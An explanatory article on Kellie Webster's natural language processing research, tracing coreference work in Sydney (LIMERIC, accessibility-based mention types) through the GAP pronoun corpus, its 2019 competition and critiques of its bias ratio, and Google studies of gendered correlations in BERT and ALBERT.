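# Kellie Webster: from coreference research to gender fairness work at Google

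## Graduate research in Sydney and the move to Google

Kellie Webster is a researcher in natural language processing, the study of software that reads and produces human language. Webster's first papers, written at the University of Sydney and published between 2013 and 2016, are about coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. From 2018, Webster published at Google on ambiguity in English and gender in language technology, and later on question answering.

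The ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, lists this work by date on its page *Kellie Webster*. The list begins with a workshop paper in 2013, followed by conference papers in 2014 and 2016. In 2015 Webster and Ben Hachey edited the proceedings of the Australasian Language Technology Association's workshop. There are no entries for 2017 and two papers for 2018, one on words that can be either nouns or verbs and one introducing GAP, a gender-balanced corpus of ambiguous pronouns. Webster then co-edited the proceedings of the first three workshops on gender bias in natural language processing (2019 to 2021), and the latest entry is from 2023. Google Research's publications page, *Kellie Webster*, includes other papers but no job title or joining date. A 2020 Google blog post gives Webster's title as software engineer.

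The evidence that Webster was a graduate student in Sydney is indirect but fairly strong. *Limited memory incremental coreference resolution* (Webster and Curran, 2014) and *Using Mention Accessibility to Improve Coreference Resolution* (Webster and Nothman, 2016) both give Webster's address as the university's School of Information Technologies and acknowledge an Australian Postgraduate Award scholarship. James Curran, of the same school, co-wrote the 2013 and 2014 papers. The papers do not show which degree Webster was studying for or whether Webster completed it.

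### Coreference and its scores

A mention is a name, noun phrase or pronoun that refers to something. In a news sentence that Webster and Nothman use as an example, the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak "called his cabinet into special session" to discuss what "he" called a grave escalation of violence. "Ehud Barak", "his" and "he" are three mentions of one man, and the name is the antecedent, the mention that the pronouns stand for. A coreference system has to sort all the mentions in a document into clusters, one for each person or thing.

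Early systems estimated how likely each pair of mentions was to match, then chained the matches together. Webster and Curran use a news report about the Cole, a damaged US Navy destroyer, to show how this can go wrong. In the report, tugs are taking "the ship" out of Aden Harbor to meet "a huge Norwegian transport vessel". A system may correctly link "the ship" to the Cole and also link it to the Norwegian vessel, because "ship" and "vessel" are near-synonyms. Each link is plausible on its own, but together they imply that the Cole is the Norwegian vessel. Comparing every possible clustering would expose the contradiction, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of mentions.

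Researchers score such systems with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the right answers that the system found. Both must be high for a system to score well. Coreference can sensibly be counted in more than one way, so the CoNLL score, named after a conference that ran competitions on the task, averages three F1 scores. MUC counts links between mentions, B³ works mention by mention, and CEAF compares whole entities.

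The right answers came from OntoNotes, the general-purpose annotated corpus used to train most systems of the 2010s. Its English part has 2,802 documents for training, 343 for tuning systems during development and 348 for the final test. The documents average only 463 words, according to *Learning to Ignore* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2020). The annotators did not mark entities mentioned only once in a document.

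Webster's first paper started from doubts about this kind of scoring. In *Examining the Impact of Coreference Resolution on Quote Attribution*, O'Keefe, Webster and colleagues (2013) judged coreference systems by their effect on another task, identifying who said each quotation in a text. They tested two established systems, Stanford and Reconcile, on two collections of news and two of fiction. For comparison, they added a naive method that matched identical names and linked each pronoun to the nearest antecedent of the right gender.

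The ranking depended on what counted as the right speaker. When a simple classifier only had to find the phrase beside the quotation ("Senator Xenophon said"), it reached 78% accuracy on *Sydney Morning Herald* articles with Stanford's clusters and 73% with the naive ones. When the cluster had to contain the speaker's clearest mention, usually a full name early in the article, the naive clusters did better, 54% to 47%. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the established systems merged characters who share a surname, and 10% of the mentions in Stanford's output were in clusters with conflicting honorifics, most of them mixing men's and women's titles. O'Keefe and colleagues found that this mistake raised the attribution scores, because the Bennets do most of the talking.

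### LIMERIC

The 2014 system, LIMERIC, addresses the Cole problem by comparing each new mention with whole clusters instead of single earlier mentions. Others had done this before, but Webster and Curran's contribution was to adapt shift-reduce parsing, an algorithm from grammatical analysis. A shift-reduce parser reads a sentence once from left to right, either moving the next word from a queue to a stack or merging it with a fragment already on the stack. In LIMERIC, the queue holds mentions and the stack holds entities, each a growing cluster of mentions.

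1. The system extracts the mentions from the document and queues them in reading order. It deliberately takes too many, because it can learn to ignore a spurious mention but cannot recover a missing one.
2. It takes the mention at the head of the queue and scores the possible moves. A shift starts a new entity, and a reduce adds the mention to an entity on the stack. Every entity on the stack gets its own reduce score, and the highest of them competes with the score for shifting.
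3. It makes the winning move.
4. It promotes the entity it has just created or extended to the top of the stack, then returns to the queue for the next mention.

When the mention of the Norwegian vessel reaches the head of the queue, Aden Harbor is on top of the stack, above a cluster containing the destroyer Cole, "its" and "the ship". The similarity between "ship" and "vessel" still favours merging the mention with that cluster, but the system can now weigh the conflicting nationalities against that similarity. The correct move is to shift the mention onto the stack instead of merging it.

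The scores are weighted sums of many clues, such as matching words, agreement in number and gender, and distance. During training, whenever the system scores a wrong move above the right one, the learning procedure raises the weights behind the right move and lowers those behind the wrong one. One group of clues records whether an entity is at the top of the stack, within five places, within ten, or further down. Webster and Curran treat the stack as an approximation of a reader's mental state, in which the most recently mentioned things are the easiest to recall. They chose the depth bands by trial and note that the values fit known limits on human short-term memory.

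LIMERIC's CoNLL scores were 63.33 on the development documents and 62.91 on the test documents. On the test documents, it scored higher than the two publicly available systems, Berkeley (61.08) and Stanford (59.23), but slightly lower than a research system called CL3M (63.30). LIMERIC was better than CL3M on MUC and CEAF but more than four points worse on B³, so their ranking depends on weighting the three measures equally.

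Some of the paper's experiments do not fit well with the picture of a reader's memory. The "limited memory" of the title is computer memory, and the system behind the main scores searched the entire stack. The top 60 entities contained 97% of the correct merges, yet restricting the search to them cut the development score to 61.31. Webster and Curran found the size of the loss surprising. Their explanation is that the system still recognised when a mention belonged to an old entity, but had to choose a wrong one if the right one was outside the top 60. They also tried clues that modelled competition between the entities on the stack, an idea with a good basis in psychology, but left them out of the final system because the score fell slightly, to 63.18.

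### Fourteen kinds of mention

Webster's 2016 paper with Joel Nothman draws on the linguist Mira Ariel's accessibility theory. In this theory, the form of an expression signals to the hearer how active its referent should already be in memory. A full name with a description suits someone new to the conversation, while a pronoun suits someone already at the centre of it. Ariel used spoken Hebrew to rank 18 forms from least to most accessible.

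Webster and Nothman turned this into 14 types for written English. They kept the distinctions between long and short descriptions and between "this" and "that", and widened the categories for people's names to cover all names. They made larger changes to two other groups. They added two types for indefinite descriptions ("a co-president"), which account for about 35% of the noun phrases the system extracted, and merged Ariel's four kinds of pronoun into one, because stress and gesture do not show in print.

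Counting how entities move between types of mention in OntoNotes confirmed the familiar pattern of names giving way to pronouns. After a pronoun, the next mention of the same entity is another pronoun 82% of the time. The finer types also showed differences that a simple division into names, nouns and pronouns hides. Two successive mentions of an entity share their main noun in 86% of cases when both are short definite descriptions, but in only 60% when both are long ones.

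To use this, Webster and Nothman gave LIMERIC an extra copy of each clue, labelled with the types of the new mention and of the closest mention in the candidate cluster. The system could then learn that a matching noun is stronger evidence between two short descriptions than between two long ones. They compared the result with an improved LIMERIC and two outside systems. One was by Fernandes and colleagues, who had won the 2012 CoNLL competition, and the other was by Björkelund and Kuhn (2014), then the strongest on record.

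| System | CoNLL score, gold annotations | CoNLL score, automatic annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | 62.36 | 60.65 |
| Björkelund and Kuhn | 64.95 | 61.63 |
| Improved LIMERIC | 64.52 | 60.46 |
| Improved LIMERIC with 14 types | 65.29 | 61.13 |

Human annotators supplied the grammatical analysis of the text for the gold column, while software supplied it for the automatic column, which is closer to ordinary use. Webster and Nothman call both results "state-of-the-art" in the abstract. That is true of the gold result, but the automatic one is half a point below Björkelund and Kuhn's, a difference they report as not statistically significant. The rise from 62.91 in 2014 to 64.52 for the improved baseline is not a reliable measure of progress either. The B³ figure fell by more than six points between the papers while CEAF rose by almost nine, which looks more like a change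 in the scoring software than in the system.

### Benchmark gains and theories of reading

Webster and Nothman's conclusion that their work offers "valuable empirical support for the psycholinguistic theory" seems too strong. A gain of 0.77 points shows that the 14 types carry information about coreference which three types miss, but not that readers store entities as memory nodes of varying activation, or that the types help for the reason Ariel gives. The order of the hierarchy is central to the theory, yet the new clues use the type numbers only as labels, so shuffling the numbers would leave the system unchanged. A better test would compare the 14 types with 14 others not based on Ariel's theory, or compare the system's difficulties with those of human readers. The counts of how mentions change form are better evidence because they describe what writers do, though other theories of discourse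 also predict that pronouns replace names.

Reading in order with a short list of entities has lasted better as an engineering method. Xia, Sedoc and Van Durme (2020), in *Incremental Neural Coreference Resolution in Constant Memory*, say that their algorithm revisits Webster and Curran's approach. They replaced the hand-written clues with a neural network and dropped any entity that the text had not mentioned for 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their system scored 79.4 on OntoNotes, against 79.6 for the model they had adapted, and needed 2 gigabytes of graphics memory where the original needed more than 11.9.

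Toshniwal and colleagues, who also cite the 2014 paper, went further and trained a network to choose which entity to forget. It scored 77.3 with room for only 20 entities, against 77.4 with unlimited room. LIMERIC had lost two points at a limit of 60, perhaps partly because its stack also filled with spurious mentions and entities mentioned only once.

However, this test is easy because the documents are short. Toshniwal and colleagues found that no OntoNotes document has more than 24 entities active at any one point. For this reason, Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) added literary texts to their competition, described in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*. In one French collection, 5% of recurring entities have more than 11,583 words between their first and last mentions. Specialised systems still beat those built on large language models in that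 competition, although the organisers expect the gap to close.

Both of the 2020 systems also look ahead in the text before settling what a mention refers to, which a human reader cannot do. In *Sentence-Incremental Neural Coreference Resolution*, Grenander, Cohen and Steedman (2022) built a shift-reduce system that receives one sentence at a time. It did substantially worse than when it could see several sentences together. In *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations*, Grenander, Cohen and Steedman (2025) describe a later system that moves each newly mentioned entity to the end of a list, much as LIMERIC promotes it to the top of the stack. In their tests, just feeding a model the text in pieces lowered its score from 82.0 to 79.6. These systems are less accurate when they read more as people do, so a high score is a poor guide to how closely a system resembles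 a reader.

### Towards the Google papers

Webster and Nothman's 2016 paper cites two researchers who co-wrote the GAP paper with Webster two years later. It cites Jason Baldridge for work with Pascal Denis on training separate models for different types of mention, and Marta Recasens for a study of entities that a text mentions only once. The citations show a shared interest, but not how Webster came to join Google.

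Researchers chose LIMERIC's clues by hand, but most of the models in Webster's later work learn in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. In fine-tuning, researchers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as the annotated documents of OntoNotes, for one task.

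## The GAP corpus and the 2019 pronoun competition

Webster's first coreference paper at Google introduced GAP, a corpus of Wikipedia passages that tests whether a system can tell whom "he" or "she" refers to. The name comes from "gendered ambiguous pronouns". In *Mind the GAP* (2018), Webster, Marta Recasens, Vera Axelrod and Jason Baldridge gave two main reasons for building it. The first was that a system can handle pronouns badly and still score well on general-purpose tests such as OntoNotes, which has many easy links between matching names. The second was that feminine pronouns made up less than 25% of the gendered pronouns in the OntoNotes test documents and less than 20% in the training documents. Smaller collections of hard pronouns existed, but people had invented the sentences in them for the purpose.

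### How GAP works

In one GAP passage about curling, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team, "moving back from Karuizawa to Kitami where she had spent her junior days". Both names belong to women, so gender does not show which of them "she" refers to. A rule that picks the nearest name would choose Motohashi. But Fujisawa is the one moving, and moving "back" to Kitami implies an earlier life there, so a reader can tell that "she" must be Fujisawa. The passage's labels are therefore true for Fujisawa and false for Motohashi.

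Webster and colleagues found such passages by searching Wikipedia for pronouns that came after two names, between them, or before both. The names had to suit the pronoun's gender, and no other suitable person could come between them and the pronoun. The search produced nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so the team sampled feminine pronouns more heavily to reach a 1:1 ratio. They noticed that many of the feminine pronouns referred to characters in film and television. They also balanced how often the first and second names were the right answer, so that a system could not gain by always favouring one position.

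Three raters then judged each of 8,604 passages. All three agreed on 73% of them, and two agreed on another 25%. The team discarded the other 194, which had no majority. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. An expert linguist who checked 30 passages agreed with the raters on 28.

The team also removed passages in which both names referred to the same person as the pronoun. This happened often with women, who were more likely to appear under a stage or married name as well as another name, so the team cut some passages with masculine pronouns to restore the balance. That left 4,454 passages with two names each, or 8,908 labels. In 490 passages, the pronoun refers to neither name.

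### The bias ratio

Webster and colleagues measured gender bias by dividing a system's F1 on feminine pronouns by its F1 on masculine ones. This ratio is 1 when the system does equally well on both and below 1 when it does better on masculine pronouns. The strongest existing system they tried was a neural network that Kenton Lee and colleagues had published in 2017 and trained on OntoNotes. On GAP's test set, it scored 60.0 on feminine pronouns and 67.7 on masculine ones, a ratio of 0.89.

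A simple rule based on grammatical parallelism did slightly better than the neural system, with an overall F1 of 66.9 against 64.0, and its ratio was 0.93. If the pronoun is a subject or direct object, the rule chooses the nearest name in the same role. Otherwise, it chooses the name closest to the pronoun in the sentence's grammatical structure. In the curling passage, it correctly chooses "Fujisawa" because "she" and "Fujisawa" are both subjects, while "Mari Motohashi's" is a possessive. The two systems are not strictly comparable, because the network was trained on OntoNotes annotations and the rule's designers knew that every pronoun would be ambiguous.

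Webster and colleagues also ran four existing systems on both GAP and OntoNotes. These were the 2017 network, a rule-based system that Heeyoung Lee and colleagues published in 2013, and two neural systems, by Clark and Manning (2015) and Wiseman and colleagues (2016).

| System | Ratio on GAP (development set) | Ratio on OntoNotes (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Heeyoung Lee and colleagues, 2013 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
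| Clark and Manning, 2015 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Wiseman and colleagues, 2016 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Kenton Lee and colleagues, 2017 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Apart from a tie on GAP, the systems rank in opposite orders on the two corpora. The 2013 system has the lowest ratio on GAP but favours feminine pronouns on OntoNotes, where the 2017 network has the lowest ratio. The ratio therefore depends on the texts as well as the system. The OntoNotes figures are also less stable, because the feminine score comes from only 104 clusters of mentions, compared with 403 for the masculine score.

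### Attention heads in a translation model

The same paper used GAP to examine the internal workings of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. When a Transformer processes a word, it draws on the other words in the text to varying degrees, called attention weights. Many components, called heads, each compute a set of these weights in parallel. Researchers had noticed that some heads seemed to link pronouns to their antecedents.

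Webster and colleagues tested this on a model trained only to translate English into German. For each of its 48 heads, they chose the name with the strongest attention link to the pronoun. Most heads scored around 46, about as well as choosing the nearest name, but one in a deeper layer scored 55.0. Combining three heads raised the score to 56.2, still well below the parallelism rule's 65.2 on the same development passages. However, the best single head was right and the rule was wrong in 13.4% of all development examples, so the two methods used partly different information.

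The result is good evidence that a model can learn information about coreference without coreference labels. It does not show that the model relies on this information when it translates, since the experiment examined the attention weights without changing them.

### The 2019 competition

In 2019, Webster helped run a public competition on GAP at the first workshop on gender bias in natural language processing. Webster, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2019) describe it in the workshop's proceedings, *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*. The competition attracted 263 teams, and Google provided $25,000 for the top three. For each passage, the teams' systems had to give the probability that the pronoun referred to the first name, the second name or neither. The organisers prepared 760 new passages on which all three raters agreed, and hid them among 11,599 unlabelled ones to discourage teams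 from labelling the passages by hand.

The organizers ranked the systems by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A system that always gave the three answers equal probability would score 1.10. The winner, Sandeep Attree, scored 0.13667, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 87% on the right answer. His system had an F1 of 96.2 and a bias ratio of 0.99.

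All eleven systems with published descriptions used BERT, a Google language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, and eight of them fine-tuned it on GAP. They were a large advance on the systems of 2018, but the task was also easier because the competition supplied the two candidate names, which GAP's original rules required systems to find themselves. BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia, the source of the passages.

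The organisers suggested that the results tended to support the hypothesis that fair datasets would be enough to solve gender bias in language processing. The evidence for this is weak. The parallelism rule, which learns nothing from data, already had a feminine-to-masculine F1 ratio of 1.00 when Webster and colleagues tested it in 2018 with the two names supplied. High scores also push the ratio towards 1. For example, a feminine score of 95.7 and a masculine score of 96.7 would give 0.99, even though the feminine score would be 30% further from perfect.

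Comparing training sets is a better test, and *The Gap on GAP* (Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2020) makes this possible with a corrected version of the ratio. Fine-tuning BERT on GAP raised it from 0.87 to 0.97. Fine-tuning on an older pronoun dataset raised it to 0.96, although only 27% of the gendered pronouns in that training set are feminine. Training on pronoun resolution may therefore matter more than gender balance. The organisers did not regard GAP as solved, and called for tests without access to Wikipedia and in languages with other pronoun systems.

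### Does the ratio measure bias?

The 2018 paper already gave reason to interpret the ratio cautiously. Choosing a name at random cannot favour either gender, but it produced a ratio of 0.90 on the development set, close to the best neural system's 0.92. Webster and colleagues inferred that passages with feminine pronouns contained more distracting names. When they limited the random choice to the two labelled names, the ratio was 1.06.

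Kocijan and colleagues confirmed this by marking every personal name in the test set. Feminine passages had an average of 6.30 names, compared with 5.55 in masculine ones. The correct name was also further from the pronoun in feminine passages. If the name nearest the pronoun is ranked 1, the correct name's average rank was 2.32 in feminine passages and 1.86 in masculine ones.

Their correction gives each passage a weight. Feminine and masculine passages must have the same total weight among passages with the same number of names, and among passages where the right name is equally far from the pronoun. Many sets of weights satisfy these conditions, so an optimisation program picks the one with the smallest side effects on the scores. They also replaced F1 with accuracy, because GAP's scoring penalises a system more for choosing the other labelled name than for choosing an unlabelled one,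 though both are equally wrong.

The weights raised the ratio from 0.85 to 1.00 for random choice and from 0.78 to 1.00 for choosing the nearest name. They made little difference to most of the 16 trained systems that Kocijan and colleagues re-scored. For SpanBERT-large, a stronger relative of BERT, the ratio went from 0.94 to 0.93. The two imbalances therefore explain why unbiased rules look biased, but not why trained systems do worse on feminine pronouns. Other differences between the passages might still explain that, since the weights correct only the two imbalances the team measured.

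Gender-swapped copies of each passage control for more of these differences at once. For *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) took 1,002 passages from fiction, each with two men and two women. They made three more versions of each passage, one swapping names within each gender and two swapping the men with the women. SpanBERT-large was 5.30 percentage points more accurate on masculine than on feminine pronouns in GAP, but only 1.85 points more accurate in Counter-GAP.

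Xie and colleagues conclude that the gap between masculine and feminine scores on GAP is not a reliable measure of gender bias. Their comparison of GAP with Counter-GAP is imperfect, because Counter-GAP uses a different type of text as well as matched passages. Their stronger evidence comes from the same books, where the model was 3.19 points better on feminine pronouns when tested on the original passages alone. Unmatched passages can therefore even reverse the apparent bias.

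They also found that opposite biases can cancel out when accuracy is averaged for each gender. BERT-large was only 0.50 points more accurate on masculine pronouns, which was not statistically significant. But its answers switched between correct and incorrect in 12.57% of comparisons across genders, against 10.28% of comparisons within the same gender, a statistically significant difference.

GAP does not consist of matched pairs that differ mainly in the pronoun's gender, although *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as effectively containing such pairs. The passage about Fujisawa, for example, has no masculine counterpart.

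### Singular "they" and newer pronouns

GAP covers only "he" and "she". Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, object that the dataset's makers don't make clear what they mean by gender or how they decided that two people had the same one. Strictly, the GAP bias ratio compares pronouns, which may not match the genders of the people they refer to.

Cao and Daumé built a test from 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. "They" makes up 35% of the pronouns and newer forms such as "ze" another 18%. The best of five systems had an F1 of only 34%. The unusual types of text may account for some of this, but the pronouns themselves also seem to have caused difficulty. In a simpler check, all the systems recognised at least 95% of uses of "he" and "she" as referring to someone. They recognised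 about 90% of uses of "they" on average, but only about 13% of the newer pronouns, and two systems recognised none of the newer ones.

In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) later set out to rewrite sentences in gender-neutral language, including singular "they", so that "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" becomes "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". Simply replacing each word is not enough, because "her" can become "their" or "them", and a verb changes only if its subject was "he" or "she".

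The team wrote an algorithm that finds these verbs by analysing the sentence's grammar and uses the language model GPT-2 to choose between forms such as "their" and "them". They ran it on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a neural network on the results, so they needed no human-written training examples. On 500 test sentences, the algorithm got 0.63% of words wrong and the network 0.99%, compared with 12.40% when the sentences were left unchanged. Both methods made more mistakes on feminine sentences, partly because "her" is ambiguous and about 70% of the gendered training sentences were masculine.

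Sun and colleagues wanted to help people use technology in a way that fits their identity, and said that systems should not guess a person's pronouns. Their method meets only part of Cao and Daumé's objection, because they excluded sentences about more than one person to avoid ambiguity. A GAP-style test needs those sentences, and "they" would make them harder to interpret. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) distinguishes plural "they", generic singular "they" ("any expert worth their salt") and singular "they" for a specific person. A system would have to choose among these uses as well as among the names.

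Language models have since improved, though unevenly. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested whether 22 models could recognise and produce a range of pronouns. Claude 4 and Llama 3 were fairly consistent across pronouns, while others, including GPT-4o mini, varied more.

### Languages in which grammar gives the answer

Webster also co-wrote *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (González, Barrett and colleagues, 2020), which criticises English tests of gender bias, including GAP. It argues that they reveal only "hallucinatory" preferences, in which a model assumes a gender without evidence. In "The surgeon put a book on his table", for example, the table could be the surgeon's own or another man's. If a model assumes that a doctor of unspecified gender is a man, the assumption is unjustified, but nothing in the text contradicts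 it.

Danish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese can distinguish a possessive that refers to the subject of the sentence from one that refers to someone else. In a Danish sentence about a surgeon and a table, "sit" means that the table is the surgeon's own and doesn't show the surgeon's gender, while "hans" (his) and "hendes" (her) mean that it belongs to someone else. A system that links "hans" to the surgeon therefore makes a grammatical error. González and colleagues combined 38 sentence templates with 60 occupations, two tenses and three pronouns to make 13,680 test sentences in each language.

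The systems made clear errors, but the gender differences were often small. A Chinese coreference system wrongly linked the masculine pronoun to the subject in 17% of cases and the feminine one in 14.6%. A Russian system made 75 such errors, all with masculine pronouns, but it was trained on few documents and linked only 475 pronouns in around 13,000 sentences. On tests of whether one sentence followed from another, models did slightly better with masculine pronouns in Danish and Chinese, and with feminine ones in Swedish and Russian.

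Machine translation showed larger differences. Google Translate translated "his" into the Danish form for the subject's own possession 93.7% of the time, but "her" only 72.9% of the time. For Russian, the figures were 69.3% and 18.1%. Because the English sentences are ambiguous, either translation could be correct, so the figures show unequal treatment of "his" and "her" more than mistakes in grammar. González and colleagues acknowledge that errors are less clear-cut in translation.

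The criticism applies less to GAP than to sentences with no right answer, because GAP's raters usually agreed on whom the pronoun meant. But they judged from context, which leaves more room for dispute than a rule of grammar does. More recent work also supports testing beyond English. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) found that a language model favoured masculine over feminine expressions after gender-neutral English wording. This preference was stronger in German, although gender-inclusive wording reduced it.

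### Newer models and the validity of the tests

Recent language models show small gender gaps on GAP but much larger ones on some other tests. In *DR.GAP*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran several models on GAP and on WinoBias, a set of invented sentences about people in stereotypically male or female occupations. Llama 3 8B had a gap of 1.7 on GAP and 44.8 on WinoBias, and QwQ-32B had gaps of 1.3 and 33.8. The two tests calculate the gap differently, so these numbers are not directly comparable.

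Of the four open models, an older one based on Llama 2 had the largest gap on GAP (5.5) and the smallest on WinoBias (7.8). It may look fair on WinoBias because it is a weak model. It scored 33% on a general knowledge test where guessing would give 25%. GAP also rarely includes passages where an occupational stereotype suggests the wrong answer, while WinoBias is designed to include them. A small gap on GAP is therefore poor evidence that a model is free of such stereotypes.

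In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found a similar problem with coreference tests in general, including GAP. The same models ranked differently on different tests, partly because the tests use different definitions of coreference. Language models beat older systems on standard tests, but often failed after small changes to the test that would not have troubled a person.

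Accuracy also doesn't measure a model's confidence in its answers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, on WinoBias and a second dataset. Most of the models were worse calibrated on feminine pronouns. The GAP bias ratio cannot detect this difference because it counts all mistakes equally, regardless of the model's confidence.

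## Experiments on gender in pre-trained language models

GAP tests finished coreference systems. By 2020, most such systems were built on pre-trained language models. Webster, Wang and colleagues studied those models directly in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020). They measured how strongly BERT and ALBERT, a version of BERT that needs less memory, associated gender with professions and other concepts. They then changed the pre-training to see if the associations weakened.

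Webster's co-authors, all at Google, were Alex Beutel, Jilin Chen, Ed Chi, Ellie Pavlick, Slav Petrov, Emily Pitler, Ian Tenney and Xuezhi Wang. The first version of the paper only thanks Chi, while the second also lists Chi as an author. The results tables are the same in both.

In the paper, the team calls its own findings "gendered correlations" and keeps "gender bias" and "fairness" for earlier work. The team explains that bias and fairness are subjective and differ between cultures, while the experiments only measure associations with two genders. The narrower term is accurate, but the team still makes a value judgement by treating lower correlations as better, which assumes that a model should not rely on these associations.

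### Four measures

The first measure uses WinoGender, a set of template sentences that Rachel Rudinger and colleagues published in 2018. Each sentence has a pronoun and two people it could refer to, one of them identified by profession. In an example from Webster's (2020) post on Google's blog, *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*, the sentence contains enough information to show that "his" refers to a nurse and not to a patient. The team calculated the Pearson correlation, r, between how readily a system linked "she" to each profession and the percentage of women in that profession in US labour statistics. An r of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and an r of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line.

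For the sentence similarity measure, a model rates how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". The team repeated this with 276 sentences and many professions, and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the same labour statistics.

In both cases, r measures how closely a model's preferences follow the labour market but not how large those preferences are. A model with tiny preferences could have a high r if they varied in line with the labour market.

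Bias-in-Bios uses real biographies from the web, and the model has to identify each person's profession. For each profession, the team calculated the difference between the percentages of women and men whom the model classified correctly. They plotted these differences against each profession's gender balance and reported the slope of the line, because the correlation (r) was about 0.7 for every model.

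The team designed the fourth measure, DisCo (short for "discovery of correlations"), to find associations that nobody had thought to look for. It has 14 templates, such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college". The researchers put a name in the first slot, and the model supplies its three most probable words for the second. A chi-squared test then checks whether each word appears more often with one gender than the other.

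Suppose the researchers try 100 women's names and 100 men's names, and "art" is in the top three for 60 of the women's names and 30 of the men's. (These numbers are invented.) If gender made no difference, we would expect "art" to be in the top three for 45 names in each group and absent for the other 55. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count, which gives 15²/45 + 15²/45 + 15²/55 + 15²/55, or about 18.2. A single test at the usual 5% level requires only 3.84 for statistical significance.

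But DisCo tests many words, so some would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 tests the level becomes 0.1%, which requires a statistic of 10.8. "Art" still passes. "History", with 55 women and 41 men, has a statistic of 3.9, which would have been enough for a single test but is too low after the correction.

A model's DisCo score is the average number of words per template that pass. One version uses first names that belong to one gender more than 80% of the time, and another uses nouns such as "the poetess". When the team assigned the names and nouns to random groups instead of genders, the score was never above 0.1, so scores of 3 or 4 are not due to chance. When the groups were genders, "art" and "music" were consistently gendered subjects of study, and "play", "cook" and "read" were gendered activities. DisCo does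 not distinguish harmful associations from harmless ones. Longer lists of names would make small differences easier to detect, so scores are comparable only when the lists are the same.

### Equal accuracy, different correlations

The main finding was that models with the same accuracy can have very different WinoGender correlations. ALBERT Base and ALBERT Large both had an F1 of 0.92 on coreference in OntoNotes, but their correlations were 0.28 and 0.50. BERT Large had an F1 of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.37.

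The best model depended on the measure. ALBERT had slightly lower DisCo scores than BERT, but BERT did better on sentence similarity and biographies. Model size did not explain the differences. The WinoGender correlations for four BERT models, from smallest to largest, were 0.28, 0.28, 0.43 and 0.37.

A second 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), suggests that much of this variation could be random. Its 40 authors include Webster, Wang and Beutel. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in language, image recognition, medicine and genomics.

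For the language experiments, the researchers pre-trained BERT Large five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task. The 100 coreference models were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On sentence similarity, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar correlations, especially on coreference, so some of the variation arises during pre-training.

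The range of 0.26 to 0.51 is almost the same as the gap between ALBERT Base and ALBERT Large. Webster and colleagues had trained their coreference classifiers five times, but had only one pre-trained copy of each public model. Their finding that equally accurate models can differ is therefore sound, and the second paper strengthens it. But the ALBERT comparison cannot show that the larger design causes stronger correlations, since another pre-training run might have reversed the order.

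D'Amour and colleagues also found that gender correlations were only slightly stronger, if at all, in more accurate models. The rank correlation between accuracy and gender correlation was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for coreference. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can be accurate without relying heavily on gender.

### Dropout and counterfactual data augmentation

Webster and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the correlations. The first was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, normally to stop it from fitting its training data too closely. They thought it might also interrupt the process by which a model strengthens associations between words. They trained the public BERT Large model for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia, raising dropout from the standard 10% to 15% for attention weights and 20% for the network's other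 internal signals. ALBERT normally has no dropout, so they added it at 5%.

The second method was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. For example, "the man who pioneered the church" is copied as "the woman who pioneered the church". The team pre-trained models from scratch on the original and swapped sentences. They had also tried training the public models further on the swapped sentences alone, which changed the correlations more but sometimes produced associations in the opposite direction.

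| Measure | BERT Large | With dropout | With augmentation | ALBERT Large | With dropout | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGender correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Bias-in-Bios slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DisCo with nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
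| DisCo with names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Coreference F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

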